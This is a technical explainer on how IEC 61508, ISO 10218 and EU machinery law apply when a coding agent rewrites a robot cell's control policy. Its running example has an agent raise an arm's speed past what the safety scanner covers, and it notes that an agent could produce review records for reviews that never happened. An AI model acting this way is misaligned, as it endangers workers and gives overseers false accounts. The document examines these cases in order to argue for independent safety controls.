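Whoever is responsible for the packing cell's scanner, safety controller and speed limit has to show that these protections will work when the control policy goes wrong. The general standard for showing this is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It covers safety functions that depend on electronics or software, and committees for machinery, process plants and other fields have based their own standards on it. Part 3 covers both software inside a safety-related system and software used to develop one (IEC, 2010). An agent that writes code for a protective stop therefore falls within its scope, even though no part of the agent ends up in the machine.

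IEC leaves certification to independent companies, and the standard doesn't settle who pays for an injury. In the foreword to *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the next edition's general part, IEC disclaims liability for any injury that results from relying on the document.

### Random and systematic failures

Relay contacts wear and eventually weld together. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail this way, but tests on many relays give a failure rate, and a second relay in series greatly reduces the danger. IEC 61508 calls such a fault a random hardware failure.

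A systematic failure has a cause in the design, the manufacturing or the procedures. It returns whenever the same conditions return, until someone removes the cause. EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, a presentation for the testing company UL Solutions, gives the examples of vague requirements, incorrect data entry and poor handling of modifications. Software fails only systematically, because code doesn't wear out. If a program misreads a certain scanner signal, every copy misreads it every time, so a backup computer running the same program doesn't protect against the error.

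The packing cell has a systematic fault, because the arm will be too fast for the scanner's settings every time someone walks in.

### The four safety integrity levels

Engineers choose the safety integrity level (SIL) of a safety function after analysing how badly the machine could hurt someone and how often. The standard has one scale for functions in frequent or continuous use and another for functions needed no more than once a year, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant.

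| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) | Probability of failing when needed (rare use) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

The scales stop at 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ because the committee considers these the best that fairly complex systems can currently achieve. People often enter the packing cell to clear jams, so the hourly scale applies to its protective stop.

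A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a whole safety function, from the scanner to the brakes. The next edition uses a separate term for the software's part, systematic capability, which is also graded from 1 to 4.

### Why testing cannot establish a SIL

If a function fails dangerously at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the probability of seeing no dangerous failure in *t* hours is e^(−*λt*). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one failure per million hours, testers need to run the function without a dangerous failure for so long that a function with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of lasting. That gives *t* = ln(20)/10⁻⁶, or about three million hours (about 340 years). EL-Sayed gives the same figure, and 4.6 million hours for 99% confidence.

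A rate of one dangerous failure per million hours is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Reaching SIL 1 would take 34 years of testing, and reaching SIL 3 would take 3,400. These figures assume that no dangerous failures occur during testing. A single one would raise the three million hours to 4.7 million.

A manufacturer could spread the hours over a fleet by running 340 identical cells for a year. That can work for a program that stays the same, and the standard has a "proven in use" route for existing software with a long record. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), an industry group's guide for assessors, lists this route's requirements. The manufacturer needs auditable records of how many copies are running and what faults users have reported, and the past use must resemble the intended use. A manufacturer that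 pools hours from several versions must justify it quantitatively.

If an agent rewrites the program every night, each version has only 24 hours to build up a record. The plant would need about 125,000 cells to collect three million hours in that time, and would have to start again the next day. Simulation is faster, but its hours count only if the simulator reproduces the situations in which people get hurt. ENPIRE's simulator did not even reproduce the friction of a sliding block well enough.

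IEC's 2025 draft states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". The standard still lets a manufacturer that has met all the requirements claim the target failure rate for a safety function. Many of those requirements concern how people specify, write, check and change the software. A SIL 2 certificate therefore means that an assessor found the development process good enough for engineers to treat the software as if it fails less than once in a million hours. It is not evidence that anyone measured that failure rate.

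According to the draft, the requirements for avoiding systematic faults rest on industry experience and judgement. Nearly all of that experience comes from software that people wrote. The same reviews and tests may catch a language model's mistakes just as well, or the model may make mistakes that reviewers aren't used to looking for. There is no comparable record for model-written code yet to show which is true, and this lack of evidence is a better reason for caution than any particular clause of the standard.

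### The software life cycle in Part 3

Part 3 divides the work into phases. The team first specifies the software's safety requirements. For a protective stop, these would state how soon after a scanner signal the program must command the stop, and what it must do if the signal disappears. The team then plans how to validate the result, designs the software, writes the code, and tests each module, the modules together, and the program on its real hardware. Validation checks the finished system against the safety requirements. Throughout, reviewers verify that each phase's output follows from that of the phase before.

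All of this requires a lot of documentation. *Can AI Code Be Safe?*, a post by the chip maker Analog Devices, counts more than 200 requirements, which together should give the software 16 properties, such as correctness, predictability and the ability to be modified safely. An assessor following the 61508 Association's guide checks that the requirements specification has a revision number, has been reviewed and approved, and was written by the people named in the project plan. The team must also keep the source code, test results and every tool used to make or test the software under version control, so that it can rebuild any earlier release.

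Higher SILs require more rigorous evidence. The standard grades rigour on an informal scale. R1 covers methods such as field trials with limited acceptance criteria, R2 covers methods such as tests with measured code coverage, and R3 covers systematic reasoning such as formal proof. SIL 1 and 2 call for at least R1, SIL 3 for at least R2 where such methods exist, and SIL 4 for the highest rigour available. ENPIRE's 50 successes in a row would probably rank as R1, and even at SIL 1 they would be one item of evidence among many.

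A change reopens the approval. Before anyone implements it, the team must analyse its effects, record who authorised it and plan the tests it calls for. If the change affects the safety requirements, the team must restart its work from those requirements. The packing cell's supervisor merged the new speed without analysing its effects.

### Who may assess the work

The people who do the work and those who assess it must be competent in it. The coming edition of Part 1 has more detailed competence requirements (IEC, 2026). The current edition already sets out how independent assessors should be of the developers. For SIL 1, the assessor should at least be someone who had no part in the work and no direct responsibility for it. For SIL 4, the assessor should come from an independent organisation, which may belong to the same company if its management and resources are separate.

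At SIL 2 the assessor can be an independent person or an independent department, and at SIL 3 an independent department or an independent organisation. The 61508 Association lists reasons to choose the stricter option, including novel technology and a lack of experience with similar designs. For now, code from a language model would usually meet both conditions, so a plant that wanted SIL 2 for a stop function written by an agent should expect to need assessors from an independent department.

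A second agent could not replace the human assessors. The standard's definitions of independence refer to people, departments and organisations, and two sessions of the same model may well share the same misunderstanding. A second agent could still help by finding faults for a human assessor to judge.

### Treating the agent as a support tool

One way to fit a coding agent into the standard is to classify it as a support tool, like a compiler. Clause 7.4.4 of Part 3 divides tools that developers use offline into three classes:

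- T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that can end up in the running program.
- T2 tools, such as test generators, can miss a fault but can't put one into the program.
- T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that contributes to the program and can put faults into it.

An agent that only writes tests would be a T2 tool, while one that writes the code is a T3 tool. An agent that writes programs while the robot is working, as in ACAP, isn't an offline tool.

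As EL-Sayed summarises the clause, developers must justify their choice of tools. For a T3 tool, they need evidence that it conforms to its specification or documentation, and measures to control the faults it might introduce. They must record which version they used and qualify each new version.

A language model fails the central requirement because no specification defines which program it should produce for a given request. It can also produce different programs for the same request on different days. A model that runs on a supplier's servers may change or disappear, which makes it hard to rebuild an old release with its original tools.

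For comparison, *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes tools from the nuclear company Framatome that meet such a requirement. Engineers specify a plant's safety functions as diagrams of connected blocks. A verified generator translates the diagrams into source code, and a certified compiler translates that into machine code. The diagrams have an exact meaning, so checkers can establish that the code does the same thing. A request to "stop the arm when someone comes near" leaves the agent to decide the distance, the reaction time and the response to a broken scanner, so checkers have no exact meaning to compare the code with.

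In practice, though, developers can justify a tool with much less. In EL-Sayed's sample justification for a SIL 2 product, a compiler is acceptable because it is highly regarded and the developers have used it successfully on many projects. Developers could say the same of a popular coding agent, but its success on earlier projects shows far less about its next piece of code than a compiler's does about the next program it compiles. A compiler applies the same translation rules to every program, so past users have tested the rules that the next program will rely on.

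The third edition will replace these classes with a risk-based scheme. In the draft rules that EL-Sayed presented, a tool that generates code needs a qualification level from 1 to 4. The level depends on how much safety relies on the tool (graded 1 to 4, like the SILs) and on where its users would detect its errors.

| Safety impact | Users detect errors in the tool's own input or output | Users detect errors in data derived from it | Neither |
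|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No minimum | Level 1 | Level 1 |
| 2 | No minimum | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| 3 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| 4 | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 4 |

At levels 3 and 4, the draft highly recommends evidence that the tool was specified and verified by its makers, which no supplier of language models could give in the sense the standard intends. At level 1, it mainly calls for user documentation and a plan of how the team will use the tool, which a coding agent could meet. If people reliably catch an agent's errors in the code, the draft sets no minimum level for impacts up to 2. The rules for tools would then have much the same result as treating the agent as an author, since nearly everything would depend on checking the code.

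### Treating the agent as an author

IEC 61508 does not require human programmers to be qualified as tools, although they make mistakes, their work varies from day to day, and nobody can state in advance what code they will write. The standard deals with this through competent people, reviews, tests and independent assessment. A team could apply all of these to an agent's code.

Companies that sell checking tools favour this approach. Qt's code analyser, Axivion, applies the same rules to all code whatever its origin, and Qt keeps AI out of the core analysis so that customers can qualify the analyser under IEC 61508. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* goes further and pairs generated code with formal proof. IAR's *AI writes the code. Who guarantees the quality?* gives the example of a generated engine-speed function that looks fine on a first read but contains an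 implicit type conversion that breaks a rule of MISRA C, a restricted form of C for safety-critical work. An analyser flags the violation automatically.

These companies profit if the market accepts their position, but they are right that such checks work equally well on anyone's code. In its post, IAR doesn't claim that the checks are enough. It leaves the developer to judge whether the logic matches the safety intent and whether the tests cover the right situations. IAR also notes that checking already takes 40% or more of development spending on safety-critical projects, so an agent that writes code faster may only lengthen the queue for review.

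An analyser could not have caught the fault in the packing cell, because changing 0.5 to 1.0 breaks no rule of any programming language. To catch it, a reviewer would have needed an earlier document recording the speed the scanner was configured for.

Peter Ladkin, a specialist in safety-critical systems, disagrees with the toolmakers. In *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), a post on the System Safety mailing list, he considers whether code developed by a language model can satisfy IEC 61508 or its counterparts for cars and aircraft, and writes that "the quick answer is 'no'". Part 3 of IEC 61508 has more than 50 documentation requirements. A model might hallucinate that it had met them all, but no human assessor would take the claim seriously. Ladkin adds that, as far as he knows, none of these standards makes provision for code from a language model.

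This is a convincing objection to an agent working alone. Agents have improved since July 2025 and could now produce 50 plausible documents overnight, which would make the problem worse. A review record is useful because it shows that a competent person looked at the code and would have objected to a mistake. If an agent generates both the code and the record, the record may describe a review that never happened.

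The objection has less force against a team that uses an agent to draft code and does the rest of the work itself. Such a team would write the safety requirements, or at least check each one, trace every requirement to code and tests, and have independent people assess the result. Ladkin's post gives no reason why software made this way should fail, and the standards neither address it nor forbid it. So code written by a language model can in principle be certified under the current edition if people can explain and answer for all of it. The team would lose much of the agent's speed. It is also much less certain that an assessor would accept the result at SIL 3 or 4, because the whole claim would depend on applying the usual requirements to a new kind of author.

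### Neural networks and ISO/IEC 22440

When the agent delivers a trained network, there are no lines of code to trace to the requirements. Ladkin reports that none of the people he knows who are working on the third edition see any way for a deep neural network to meet Part 3. Many of them have been working on a separate document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, about how designers may enclose such networks within critical systems.

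ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, was a first attempt to address functional safety for AI systems. It provides information but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition. The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can build and review Class I technology using existing safety standards. Existing standards only partly cover Class II, but additional methods can fill the gaps. No known methods are sufficient for Class III. According to the report, deep learning models will probably fall mostly into Class II or III.

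The report also classifies systems by how they use AI. Level A is AI inside the safety-related system. Level B is AI used only to develop that system, which would include a coding agent. Level C is AI outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly, and Level D is AI separated enough to have no effect on safety. The report identifies no adequate methods for Class III technology at Levels A, B or C. At Level D, existing safety concepts are enough for every class, and the report allows a system to continue learning in operation only at this level.

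If a large language model belongs in Class III, as seems likely for now, TR 5469 gives no method for justifying its use, even as a development tool. The team would have to rely on checking the code and leave the model out of the safety argument. Ladkin's *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* criticises the report's account of how AI components behave, and Ladkin considers it an open question how to verify a machine-learned component for safety-critical use.

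TS 22440 is meant to turn this into requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, the requirements will cover AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard an AI-controlled machine, and AI that people use to design, develop and verify safety functions. The last of these would apply directly to coding agents. The specification is unfinished. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

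The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. IEC (2026) records that voting on Part 3 closed on 13 November 2026, but doesn't yet list it as published. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the edition. The 2025 draft covered Class I algorithms, but Class II algorithms only in combination with TS 22440. If the final text keeps that wording, the new edition may refer developers to a specification that doesn't exist yet. A company that wants a SIL for a humanoid's learned balance controller would then have to wait for both documents.

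### Which parts of the packing cell need a SIL

The protective stop needs a safety integrity level (SIL), or the equivalent performance level that robot standards generally use. The stop includes the scanner and its settings, the safety controller and its program, and the circuit that cuts the arm's power. The 61508 Association's guide requires safety-related configuration data to have permitted ranges and protection against unauthorised changes, so an agent that resized the scanner's detection zone would be modifying the safety function even if it changed no code. If the plant relies on a maximum speed to keep the stopping distance short, the function that enforces that limit also needs a SIL.

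The control policy doesn't need to be certified, and neither does the software that recognises parts and plans grips, as long as the plant can show that none of it can interfere with the safety functions. Where safety and other functions share software, the guide treats all of it as safety-related unless the designers show that the functions are adequately independent. If the plant ran the policy and the stop function on one computer without showing this, every nightly edit by the agent would be a change to safety software.

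Separate hardware wasn't enough in the original example, because the agent could still make the arm move too fast for the stop. That arguably puts the policy at Level C on the TR 5469 scale, where a Class III neural network has no accepted route to approval. If the safety controller limits the arm to 0.5 metres per second, and the analysis finds no other way for the policy to undermine the stop, the same network moves to Level D, where existing standards suffice. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a safety architecture with a similar aim, which the German institute developed for Hitachi so that industrial robots can safely use AI-based controllers.

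The stop would need approval again if the limit were raised, the scanner were moved, or a heavier gripper made the arm slower to stop. Someone would have to measure the stopping distance again, adjust the scanner and validate the result, and an independent assessor would have to examine the change.

The plant might also want the agent to write the safety controller's program. That program would have to go through the full life cycle, but it could be very short, since the standard tells designers to keep the safety-related part of the software as small as practicable. People could read every line, test every combination of its few inputs, and perhaps have a computer check a proof. It would have a much better chance of being certified than the thousands of lines of code, or millions of weights, that control the box packing.

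## ISO 10218: an agent speeds up a robot arm in a guarded cell

IEC 61508 explains how to justify a safety function, but it doesn't specify which functions a robot needs or how early a scanner must detect someone. ISO 10218 specifies both for industrial robots. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published new editions of the standard's two parts in February 2025, the first full revision since 2011.

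### Who counts as the integrator

Part 1 is mainly for robot manufacturers. BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-1:2025* (2025), the British edition, describes its subject as "an incomplete machine" because a bare arm has no tool or task. Part 2 is for integrators and covers the robot application and the robot cell. According to BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), the application includes the robot, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting machinery. A cell is the application together with the safeguards that protect people from it. The packing cell's control policy is a task program, so an agent that edits it changes something Part 2 covers, even if it doesn't change the arm or the scanner.

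Part 2 applies even to users who buy equipment and assemble a cell themselves, although many of them assume it doesn't. Nelson Shea (2025), who oversees compliance at the robot maker Universal Robots and led the development of ISO's earlier specification for robots that work alongside people, points out in *Warning! Explicit Content* that the requirements cover the work of integration, whoever does it. By the same logic, a plant that lets an agent rewrite the task program has taken on part of the integrator's job and the duties that come with it, even if the agent does the work.

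The integrator must assess the risks using ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery, then choose safety functions, check that they work and give the user a handbook. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the old and new editions of ISO 10218 clause by clause in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. They found that the risk assessment must now cover 22 kinds of task instead of ten, including changes to the application and the integration of software. The handbook must state the response times and settings of the safety functions and, for robots that slow down or stop as people approach, the stopping distances. With such a handbook, the supervisor could have checked the assumptions behind the scanner's settings before merging the change.

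ISO 10218 is voluntary, but in the EU a manufacturer who follows it may presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives 7 September 2026 as the date this presumption starts for the new edition, under the current Machinery Directive. The presumption doesn't settle who pays for an injury, and BSI warns that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

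### The levels Part 2 requires

The 2011 edition generally required PL d for every safety function. The new one lists the functions separately and gives each a default level.

| Safety function | Intended result | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | All hazardous functions cease | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | The hazardous functions that the protective device controls cease | PL d or SIL 2 |
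| Reduced speed | Speed stays at or below a set value of at most 250 mm/s | PL d or SIL 2 |

All three functions are mandatory. IBF Solutions explains that a designer may depart from a default level only after a more comprehensive risk assessment. The emergency stop has the lowest level of the three. It is a backup that depends on somebody noticing the danger and pressing a button, whereas the protective stop has to work automatically.

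The packing arm's original speed of 0.5 metres per second is twice the maximum for "reduced speed". An enforced limit of 0.5 metres per second would be a "monitored speed" under the new edition, which lets the integrator choose the value.

### How far away the scanner must detect a person

The arm has to be standing still by the time a person reaches it. ISO's technical specification for collaborative robots, ISO/TS 15066, gave a formula for the necessary distance in 2016. Part 2 has absorbed it into Annex L, which is binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out its terms. With a constant walking speed of 1.6 metres per second and steady braking, it becomes

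*S* = 1.6 × (*T*r + *T*s) + *v* × *T*r + *v*²/(2*a*) + margins

Here *T*r is the time the system takes to react, *v* is the arm's speed, *a* is its braking deceleration, and *T*s = *v*/*a* is the time it takes to brake. The first term is how far the person walks before the arm stops. The second and third are how far the arm travels, first at full speed and then while braking. Suppose the packing cell reacts in 0.1 seconds and the arm brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared.

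| | Arm at 0.5 m/s | Arm at 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Braking time | 0.2 s | 0.4 s |
| Distance the person walks | 0.48 m | 0.80 m |
| Distance the arm moves before braking | 0.05 m | 0.10 m |
| Distance the arm moves while braking | 0.05 m | 0.20 m |
| Separation before margins | 0.58 m | 1.10 m |

The margins allow for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot, and for how far a body part can reach into the scanned area before the scanner detects it. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses 2 centimetres for each error and 8 for the reach, which would bring the two distances to 0.70 and 1.22 metres. A scanner near the floor that detects only legs needs a much larger allowance, because people lean and reach ahead of their feet. The margins are the same at both speeds, so the faster arm needs an extra 0.52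 metres whatever their size.

Most of that extra distance is the additional 32 centimetres the person walks because the arm takes longer to brake. A reviewer who considered only the arm's braking distance would have seen an increase of 15 centimetres and might have thought the margins were large enough.

In the worst case, the person and the arm are heading straight for each other. If nobody changes the scanner's settings and the margins are used up, they collide about 0.23 seconds after the scanner detects the person. The arm is still moving at 0.67 metres per second, faster than it ever moved before the agent's change. Most people who walk in to clear a jam would come to no harm, so the plant might run the cell for months without noticing the fault.

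Another standard, ISO 13855, has a simpler formula for fixed protective devices such as light curtains. Drives and Controls' *Safety standard EN ISO 13855* gives the 2024 version as *S* = (*K* × *T*) + *D*DS + *Z*, where *K* is the person's approach speed, *T* is the total stopping time and the other two terms are allowances. The designer measures *S* to the edge of the danger zone, so the formula doesn't include the arm's own movement. The distance before allowances rises from 0.48 to 0.80 metres, so the old settings are again too short.

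Both calculations assume that the arm always brakes at the same rate, but real stopping distances also vary with the load and how far the arm is extended. Part 1 lets manufacturers build in functions that limit the stopping time or distance. Hartmann and colleagues report that for robots without these functions, manufacturers must measure the stopping performance at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum speed, load and extension. An integrator should use the data for the conditions in the cell.

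### A speed limit in the safety controller or in ordinary code

In one version of the packing cell, the safety controller enforces the limit of 0.5 metres per second, so the agent's change can't take effect. Depending on the design, the controller either holds the arm at 0.5 or stops it as soon as it exceeds the limit. The plant may lose a night's production, but safety doesn't depend on whether an agent, a contractor or a technician wrote the change.

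In the other version, the speed limit was a number in the control policy, 0.5. The integrator read it, measured how far the arm travelled when stopping from that speed, and set the scanner accordingly. People's safety depended on the limit, but nobody had listed it as a safety function. Part 2 requires integrators to protect safety settings against unauthorised changes and to use checksums, short codes that change if any setting does. Neither requirement was applied to the limit, because it wasn't listed. The new cybersecurity clauses would not have helped either, since the agent had permission to edit the file.

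In this version, the mistake is made when the cell is designed. Himmelsbach and colleagues note that the separation distance can be a fixed number if the designer calculates it from worst-case values. For an arm with no enforced speed limit, the worst case is its top speed. If that is 2 metres per second, the formula gives 2.44 metres, so a plant short of floor space would understandably prefer to rely on the speed set in the program. Human programmers might have left that speed alone for years, but an agent told to pack more boxes per hour would probably try changing it right away.

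A third design lets the distance vary with the speed. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a monitor surrounds each link of a robot arm with a virtual sphere and recalculates its radius every tenth of a second, enlarging it as the robot speeds up. Safety interventions made production in that system take 11% longer. In the packing cell, such a monitor would have widened the detection distance to 1.10 metres as soon as the arm sped up. A plant could rely on the monitor only if it reached the required performance level and the agent could not edit it.

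*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) puts the separation rule into the robot's control software, which predicts how close a person and the robot would come during a stop and constrains the robot's motion accordingly. This is a far better rule than a fixed number, but the agent can remove it just as easily if the rule is in a file the agent may rewrite.

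Automatic tuning can also extend to the safety settings. The software in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) tracks where people stand in a cell, works out permissible speeds and distances, and proposes a new safety configuration. It then compares the proposal with the old configuration on cost, cycle time and use of space. This could help an integrator, but someone clearing a rare jam may stand where nobody stood during data collection. A person has to validate each proposal before it reaches the safety controller. If an agent could apply the proposals itself, the safety controller would no longer be an independent check on the agent.

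### Four changes that a speed limit would not catch

Enforcing the speed limit fixes the original example, but an agent trying to pack faster can try other changes. Several of these can invalidate the risk assessment even while the scanner, the protective stop and the speed limit all work as designed.

The agent might have the arm carry two boxes at once. If the heavier load reduces the braking from 2.5 to 1.5 metres per second squared, the required separation distance at 0.5 metres per second rises from 0.58 to 0.83 metres. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar case, in which weaker braking, a slower reaction and less certain sensing raise the required distance from about 1.90 to 2.86 metres. Weaker braking accounts for 0.70 metres of the increase. Wear and heat can also weaken braking, so the existing distance can become too short even if nobody edits anything.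 A robot with a stopping-distance limit might detect the problem, unless the limit relies on a payload figure that someone entered for a single box.

The contents of the boxes matter too, because the same program could move dangerous or harmless items. BSI contrasts a hot metal bolt, which is small but dangerous, with a box of paper tissues, which is large but harmless.

A new path can be dangerous without being faster. If the agent moves the drop-off point 30 centimetres towards the opening where people walk in, the arm may be 30 centimetres closer to them when the scanner detects them. The path might also pass near a conveyor post, and the arm could pin someone against it instead of pushing them aside. Integrators can set the safety controller to keep the arm within a boundary. This catches such changes if the boundary encloses only the space they assessed, but not if it allows the arm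 its full reach.

A gripper that squeezes less may save time but throw a box when the arm swings round, and one that squeezes harder can crush a finger. Part 2's list of hazards now has a separate table for grippers and other tools, and the integrator would normally assume a certain grip force when assessing the risks. As in ENPIRE, what matters is whether anything outside the agent's control enforces that force.

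The smallest edit, turning the tool, can have the largest effect. If the gripper used to lead with a flat face of 10 square centimetres and now leads with a corner of 1 square centimetre, the same force on someone's arm produces ten times the pressure. Speed and force stay the same, so a safety controller that monitors only those would not detect the difference.

### Where the safety controller is enough

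When a plant has a certified safety controller and a fenced cell whose gate stays locked until the arm is still, it hardly matters who writes the control policy. Nobody can be within reach of the moving arm, so its speed, path and tool angle don't endanger anyone outside. The fence must still be strong enough to stop a thrown box. If opening the gate only triggers a stop, the required distance from the gate to the arm depends on the stopping time, as it does with a scanner.

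The packing cell can come close to this if the integrator assesses every program the arm could run within the enforced limits, instead of only the current one, and assumes the arm's full payload, the whole permitted space and the worst tool angle. The cell will be larger or slower as a result, but an agent can then rewrite the policy every night without a new assessment, as long as nobody changes the limits or the equipment. A plant that assesses only the current program has to review every edit, so it has far more to review if an agent edits the program every night than if a technician does so twice a year.

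The argument is weaker when the application allows the robot to touch people. Under a method called power and force limiting, the arm can keep moving near a person as long as a collision would stay below certain limits. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains that the permitted speed depends on the force a body region can tolerate, the region's stiffness, and the effective masses of the robot and the region. For a given region, the speed is proportional to √(1/*m*r + 1/*m*h), where *m*r is the robot's effective mass and *m*h the region's. If a heavier load doubles the robot's effective mass from 5 to 10 kilograms, the permitted speed falls by about a quarter for a chest with an effective mass of 40 kilograms, but by less than 3% for a hand of 0.6 kilograms. A reviewer would therefore have to know which part of the body the new path might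 hit.

Part 2 gives limits for 29 body regions and requires the integrator to measure the forces and pressures of the contacts that can occur. Those measurements apply to the tool, angle and load tested. A safety controller can limit speed and force, but it usually cannot detect that the policy now moves the gripper corner first. So where the robot can contact people, the approval still has to cover the policy, however reliable the controller is.

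Part 1 generally requires only PL b for the safety functions of very weak robots. These belong to a new Class I, for arms that weigh no more than 10 kilograms, push with no more than 50 newtons and move no faster than 250 millimetres per second. But Part 1 covers the arm only as an incomplete machine, and a weak arm holding a blade can still cut someone.

### Mobile robots and humanoids

A robot on wheels can endanger people who never entered its cell. Part 2 of ISO 10218 (ISO, 2025) excludes the hazards of mobility when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform, so an integrator has to find the rules for driving elsewhere. Driverless industrial trucks already have their own standard, but ISO's new standard for industrial mobile robots was still a working draft in mid-2026.

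A balancing robot relies on its control policy to stop safely, so the policy also determines how quickly it can stop. The robot can topple over if it stops too abruptly, and if the stop command arrives mid-step, it has to put its foot down first. Ding and colleagues estimate that their humanoid needs up to about 1.1 seconds from detection to standstill, almost all of it spent stopping. In that time a person can walk 1.76 metres, in a cell that measures 3 by 1.5 metres, and the robot may also be walking towards them.

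The team cut the robot's communications in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a stable standstill in all twelve trials. With 95% confidence, twelve trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 22%. An agent that retrains the robot to walk faster could change both the stopping time and the chance of a fall, so the team would need to repeat these tests for every new version.

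Most robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stable when standing still, according to the engineering association IEEE (2025). Balancing robots were already at work in industrial facilities without an ISO safety standard, according to the proposal for a new one. That standard, ISO 25785-1, had reached the committee draft stage by mid-2026, at which national bodies comment on the text. It covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels. A second part, on integrating them into applications, is to follow separately, so for now nobody has the duties towards a humanoid that ISO 10218-2 gives the integrator of an arm. In *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, says the work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would end around mid-2028.

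China is moving faster. Its market regulator has approved six national standards for humanoids, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). The one named in the report covers how the robots perceive their surroundings, and meeting it would not certify that a robot can stop safely. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan that would add many more by 2028, some of them on safety. A separate Chinese programme aims to be able to deploy humanoids on the scale of 10,000 by the end of 2026, well before ISO expects to finish.

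Until these standards exist, a plant that wants an agent to retrain its humanoid can use a fenced cell. The plant would have to keep people farther away than the robot could reach while stopping or falling, and let them in only when the robot is secured and can't topple.

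## The EU Machinery Regulation: when a new policy makes someone the manufacturer

Unlike ISO 10218, which is voluntary, machinery law is binding. On 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), replaces a directive from 2006. The regulation makes the manufacturer responsible for showing that a machine is safe. It also sets out when someone who changes a machine becomes its manufacturer, and a software change can be enough.

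### What the manufacturer signs

The manufacturer is normally the company that makes a machine, or has it made, and sells it under its own name. For the packing cell, this is usually the integrator. The maker of the bare arm signs only a declaration of incorporation, a lesser document for "partly completed machinery". A factory that builds a cell for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. According to recital 35 of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), one of the numbered explanations at the start of the law, it has all of a manufacturer's duties and must meet them before it puts the machine into service.

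Before the cell first runs, the manufacturer has to assess its risks and design it to meet the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III. The manufacturer then compiles the technical documentation, carries out a conformity assessment, signs the declaration of conformity, and attaches the CE marking. Signing the declaration makes the manufacturer responsible for the machine's compliance. Member states set the penalties for breaking these rules, while other laws cover compensation for an injured person.

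A manufacturer has all of these duties, and signs for the code, whether a programmer or an agent wrote it. But recital 31 justifies leaving the assessment to the manufacturer on the ground that it knows the design and production process in detail. A company that accepts a finished policy from an agent may not have that knowledge.

The authorities can also demand the source code or "programming logic" in the documentation if they need it to check compliance. The Regulation defines source code as software written to be "unambiguous and understandable to humans". This definition covers a program an agent writes, but not the weights of a trained network. For a network, the authorities would have to rely on the programming logic, which the Regulation doesn't define.

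The regulation exempts machines built specially for research and for temporary use in laboratories. ENPIRE's stations would therefore probably have needed no declaration even in Europe, but a plant that moved one to a production line would have to sign a declaration.

### When a notified body has to check

Annex I lists the machines and components for which the manufacturer's own assessment may not be enough. A notified body must take part in assessing anything in Part A. For anything in Part B, the manufacturer can do without one if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards whose references the Commission has published for this purpose.

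Industrial robots are in neither part. Part B includes logic units for safety functions and devices that detect people, so the makers of the packing cell's safety controller and scanner face stricter rules than the integrator who combines these components with an arm.

Part A has two entries on machine learning, one for safety components sold separately and one for systems built into a machine. Both apply only to those with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". According to Recital 54, such systems depend on data and are opaque, autonomous and connected, which can make harm more likely and more severe. When the system is part of a machine, the notified body assesses only that system, not the whole machine, as the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026)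 confirm.

Recital 55 excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. This exclusion clearly covers ordinary code for a protective stop, but not a person detector that keeps learning on the factory floor. A network frozen after training is harder to classify, because the Regulation never defines "self-evolving".

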